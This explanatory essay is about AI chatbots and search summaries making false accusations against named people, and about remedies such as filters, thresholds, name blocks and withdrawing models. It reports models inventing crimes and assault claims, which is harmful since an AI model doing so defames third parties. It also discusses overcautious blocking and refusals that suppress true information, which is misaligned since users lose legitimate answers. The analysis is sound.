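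A product can label weak sources instead of excluding them. NewsGuard's paid browser extension has done this inside ChatGPT and Gemini since May 2026, but Novaknown notes that the chatbots' developers did not build it in. The rating can alert a reader to a partisan site, but by then the model has already used the site's claims. It also applies to the publisher rather than the statement, so a court report about a different Edda Marlowe could carry an excellent rating. A developer that used ratings to choose sources would have to decide whose ratings to trust. Some conservatives accuse NewsGuard of the kind of slant that critics see in Wikipedia's list of reliable outlets.

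### While the model writes

Instructing a model to keep attributions may not achieve much, judging by Liu and colleagues' inconclusive test. A developer could instead make the model fill in a form for each accusation before writing the answer, recording who made the accusation and when, how the accused replied and how the matter ended. Other software could then reject any draft that left out one of these details. For the treasurer's lawsuit, this would preserve Marlowe's denial and the withdrawal in June 2024. If the search had missed the withdrawal, the outcome field would be blank, and the answer could give the date of the newspaper report instead of implying that the case was still open.

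The method makes answers longer, and many users want short ones. Answers would also include an objection to almost every unflattering claim, which raises the dispute over false balance again.

A second model can compare each damaging sentence with the passage cited for it, and delete or rewrite any that the passage does not support. The Munich court expected this kind of check from Google. If Keene's account is right, it would have caught the claim about a life sentence that was credited to Wikipedia. It should also catch "falsified" where the source has "accused of falsifying". But checking models make mistakes and often disagree, as they did in the study by Park and colleagues.

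By Oumi's figures, deleting every claim that the cited text does not support would remove about a third of the claims in AI Overviews, including many true ones. Checking only accusations would avoid most of that loss, but the software would then have to recognise accusations, which is hard because some are only implied. For example, "She left shortly before the auditors arrived" suggests that Marlowe did something wrong without directly accusing her.

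The check can fail completely when an answer confuses two people with the same name. The court report on the bookkeeper fully supports the sentence "Edda Marlowe served two years for fraud", so the checking model would have to determine whether the report and the answer are about the same person. The check also cannot detect a mistake in the source, or a missing denial when every sentence in the answer is accurate.

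The system can also leave out any accusation in which its confidence is below a threshold, which the developer has to choose. Kalai and colleagues proposed this kind of threshold rule for tests.

### A stricter threshold in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 draft sentences that accuse a named person of wrongdoing, and researchers establish that 9,000 are true and 1,000 false. The system has given each sentence a confidence score. The scores are well calibrated, so about 80% of the sentences with a score of 0.8 are true.

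| Threshold (invented data) | False accusations shown | True accusations shown | False share of those shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 8,700 | 5.4% |
| 0.8 | 200 | 8,000 | 2.4% |
| 0.95 | 50 | 6,650 | 0.7% |

A threshold of 0.5 removes 500 false accusations and 300 true ones. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 removes another 150 false accusations but also 1,350 true ones, or nine true ones for each false one.

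As the threshold rises, each further increase removes more true statements for every false one, because sentences with higher scores are more often true. Among sentences whose score is exactly *t*, a share *t* is true and a share 1 − *t* is false, so removing them removes *t*/(1 − *t*) true statements for each false one. That ratio is 4 at a threshold of 0.8 and 19 at 0.95. A developer who chooses 0.95 in effect treats one false accusation as being as harmful as the loss of 19 true ones.

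Many people would accept losing some true statements to avoid an invented murder conviction, but they might not if the missing statements were warnings about a dangerous surgeon. The 2,350 true accusations missing at 0.95 would also tend to be the less widely reported ones. A politician's famous conviction appears in thousands of documents and would probably get a high score, while misconduct that one local newspaper uncovered last week would not.

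Real scores are unlikely to be this well calibrated. The false sentence about Marlowe's prison term might score 0.97 because several court reports seem to confirm it, and it would then pass every threshold in the table.

### What the developers' own rules require

OpenAI ranks the possible responses to an uncertain question, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A model should omit uncertain details that the answer does not need. For example, a summary of Marlowe's career would leave out a doubtful prison sentence.

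The model should also express more doubt when an error would do more harm, but the rule describes that harm as "potential consequences to the user". The person with the most to lose from a false accusation is usually not the user. A donor who wrongly avoids Northfold can give to another charity, while Marlowe may lose her job. OpenAI's separate rule on accuracy is broader and refers to "real-world harm".

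Anthropic's rules for its Claude models explicitly cover harm to third parties. Claude should consider how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, and how many people it affects. The rules also generally set a higher standard for what Claude does without being asked, so Claude should be more careful about mentioning a prison sentence unprompted in an answer about Marlowe's career than about discussing one when a user asks. The rules list "defamation concerns" among the legal risks that call for delicacy.

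Under OpenAI's rules, its models "must not respond to requests for private or sensitive information about people", even if it is available online. They may provide generally public information about public figures, and should cite sources for personal data where possible. No instruction in a conversation can override the privacy rule, but the advice on expressing uncertainty is a "guideline", the lowest level of authority OpenAI gives its rules.

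The two companies differ somewhat on contested subjects. OpenAI wants models to describe significant views in proportion to their acceptance and the evidence for them, which is close to Wikipedia's policy, and to use subjective terms only when quoting or citing a specific source. One of its example answers calls Islamic State a "designated terrorist organization" and names the United States, the United Nations and the European Union among those that designated it. Anthropic prefers "neutral terminology over politically loaded terminology" where possible. A chatbot following OpenAI's rule could report that the Tolland Project had called Northfold extremist, whereas Claude, following Anthropic's, might look for a milder term.

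OpenAI and Anthropic both see drawbacks in refusing to answer. OpenAI describes refusing to discuss a polarising subject as "itself a form of agenda" in its rule "No topic is off limits". Anthropic tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe.

Google has been more willing to refuse. In 2024 it began making Gemini decline many questions about elections, and later extended this to political figures. In July 2025, xAI published instructions for Grok to look for sources representing all sides and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. These instructions might protect a politician from a slanted label, but they could also lead Grok to discount a newspaper's well-founded judgment.

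Publishing a rule does not ensure that a model follows it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models comply. OpenAI also revised the rules on 18 August 2026, partly to clarify how a model should treat false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The question "Why did Edda Marlowe go to prison?" contains such a premise, and a model that accepts it has to invent a crime to answer.

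### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when it tried to write "David Mayer". Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists five other names that had the same effect and discusses the likely reasons. TechSpot describes false statements about two of the men.

| Name | Who he is | Likely reason for the block |
|---|---|---|
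| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | ChatGPT falsely claimed he had been in prison for bribery; he threatened to sue |
| Jonathan Turley | American law professor | ChatGPT linked him to a sexual harassment scandal that never happened |
| Guido Scorza | Italian data protection expert | He asked OpenAI to delete his data under the GDPR |
| David Mayer | Perhaps a theatre historian in Britain | Terrorist watch lists had confused him with a man who used the same name |
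| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard professor | Unknown, including to him |
| David Faber | Uncertain | Unknown |

An article in the AI Incident Database by the journalist Benj Edwards explains that the block was a filter that stopped the model's text before it reached the user. Edwards maintained that he knew why the names were on the list, but Techdirt thought he was speculating like everyone else. Edwards replied in the comments that OpenAI had introduced the filter in April 2023, after settling with Hood, to prevent false statements about people. That explains Hood's case and probably Turley's, but not why the list included Zittrain, who had never complained.

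The filter worked within ChatGPT. TechSpot reports that even entering a name backwards and asking ChatGPT to reverse it did not get past the filter. But Willison (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, noted that the filter did not affect OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build products on its models. OpenAI had therefore hidden the problem in its own app without correcting the model, and another company's product could still have produced the bribery claim about Hood.

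The block also stopped far more than the false statements. Hood had been a whistleblower in the bribery affair, and ChatGPT could no longer provide that information either. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* found that typing a blocked name anywhere in a conversation triggered the error. Particle.news' *ChatGPT Blocks Certain Names, Raising Concerns Over AI Content Filters* mentions that blocking common names could disrupt users such as teachers. A teacher with a David Mayer in the class might have been unable to get help with a list of pupils. Someone could perhaps have prevented ChatGPT from summarising a document by adding one of the names to it.

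OpenAI soon unblocked David Mayer, but the other five names still produced errors when The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* appeared. Techdirt considers such blocks a cheap way to avoid nuisance threats, but thinks they cannot work for long as more people complain. It would rather hold users responsible when they publish false output without checking it.

Eugene Volokh's proposal to block the false assertion instead of the name would have avoided much of this damage. ChatGPT could have discussed Hood, including his part in exposing the bribery, as long as it did not claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. But such a filter is harder to build than one that only matches a name.

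### Suppressing a summary and withdrawing a model

Google can stop showing an AI Overview for a particular search and leave the ordinary results in place. Readers can still open every page, so they lose much less than if a chatbot refused to answer. But people search for the same person in many ways. Keene complained about Overviews for two different searches, and suppressing the Overview for one would not have affected the other. Google could suppress Overviews for every search that includes his name, but that would also remove those about other people called Jimmy Keene.

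Withdrawing a whole model is the broadest response. At the end of October 2025, Google removed Gemma, a family of models that developers can download and adapt, from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had complained in a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which TechCrunch's *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio* quotes. When asked "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", Gemma had generated a claim that a state trooper accused her of pressuring him to obtain prescription drugs and of non-consensual acts during a 1987 campaign. Blackburn replied that none of this was true and that the campaign took place in 1998. Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* reports that the trooper was fictitious and the links in the answer were bogus.

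Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio hours after Senator Marsha Blackburn published her letter, according to Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint*. Google was vague about its reasons, but said that people who were not developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, a use it had not intended. In a later statement from her office, *ICYMI in TechCrunch* (2025), Blackburn accused Google of a long history of "targeting, censoring, and smearing conservatives". One fabricated answer is weak evidence of political bias, since models also invent accusations against people with no political profile, such as Arve Hjalmar Holmen.

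The withdrawal made it less likely that an ordinary visitor would ask Gemma about Blackburn, but it did not correct the model. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API, and those who had downloaded it kept their copies. People who had used it in AI Studio for unrelated work lost access to it there.

### Correcting the source or the model

If the false statement comes from a web page, the best remedy is to correct the page and then have the search system collect it again. This also helps people who read the page without using a chatbot. But copies of the old version on other websites could still outnumber the corrected page in the material given to the model.

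When a model confuses two people, there is no incorrect page to fix, but a developer could store a short note saying that the director and the bookkeeper are different people, and give it to the model whenever Marlowe's name comes up. This would preserve accurate information about both women. The developer would have to verify the note, since people might otherwise submit flattering accounts of themselves, and the model might still confuse the two women if the retrieved pages suggested they were the same person.

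Engineers can try to correct errors in recall by editing the model. A method called ROME, published in 2022, changed numerical settings in one layer of a small model so that it wrote as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. In later experiments, edited models often failed to adjust related facts, and large numbers of edits could damage their other abilities. The method also works best when there is a definite fact to replace. A model that invents a crime for Marlowe in one answer out of 200 may contain no stored claim about her that anyone could edit.

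Retraining can address a whole class of errors. A developer might train the model on many examples in which it declines to name a crime for someone with no known convictions, which could protect even people who have never complained. Retraining takes longer than adding a filter, and the model may become too cautious and deny knowledge of real convictions. A developer would need to test for both invented crimes and denied convictions, because a drop in invented crimes could simply mean that the model was refusing more often.

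### Who pays for over-removal

Over-removal means taking out true or fairly reported statements along with the false ones. It is hard to notice, because a reader who gets an answer that omits the treasurer's lawsuit can't tell that anything is missing. Hardly anyone will complain that a chatbot left out a true accusation, while Marlowe has a strong reason to complain about a false one.

Powerful people are well placed to take advantage of this. Blackburn had a genuine grievance, and Google acted within hours of her letter's publication. Keene alleges that a statement he reported in June 2025 came back a year later. The cases are not fully comparable, since taking a model off one website is much easier than fixing search summaries, but a senator's public letter attracts attention that an ordinary complaint form does not. Anthropic gives the public an email address and a thumbs-down button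 for reporting inaccurate output, which is a start for people without lawyers. However, the button is useless to someone who has only heard about an answer secondhand.

Developers have an incentive to delete rather than investigate, so a rich person with something to hide could have lawyers send each of them a long list of supposed errors. Developers could make this harder by asking for evidence, blocking only the specific claims they have found to be false, and reviewing old blocks. They could also publish what they remove and why, hiding names where necessary. ChatGPT's users had to find the six names by trial and error.

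Small organisations may have the opposite problem. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that liability will make answer engines cautious enough to stop naming ambiguous businesses. The prediction has no data behind it, but the incentive is plausible. A famous charity has many sources to confirm which organisation an answer is about, while Northfold has few. If another charity has a similar name, the developer's safest choice would be to leave both out of a list of places to donate. Northfold would then lose donations even though nobody had made a false statement about it.
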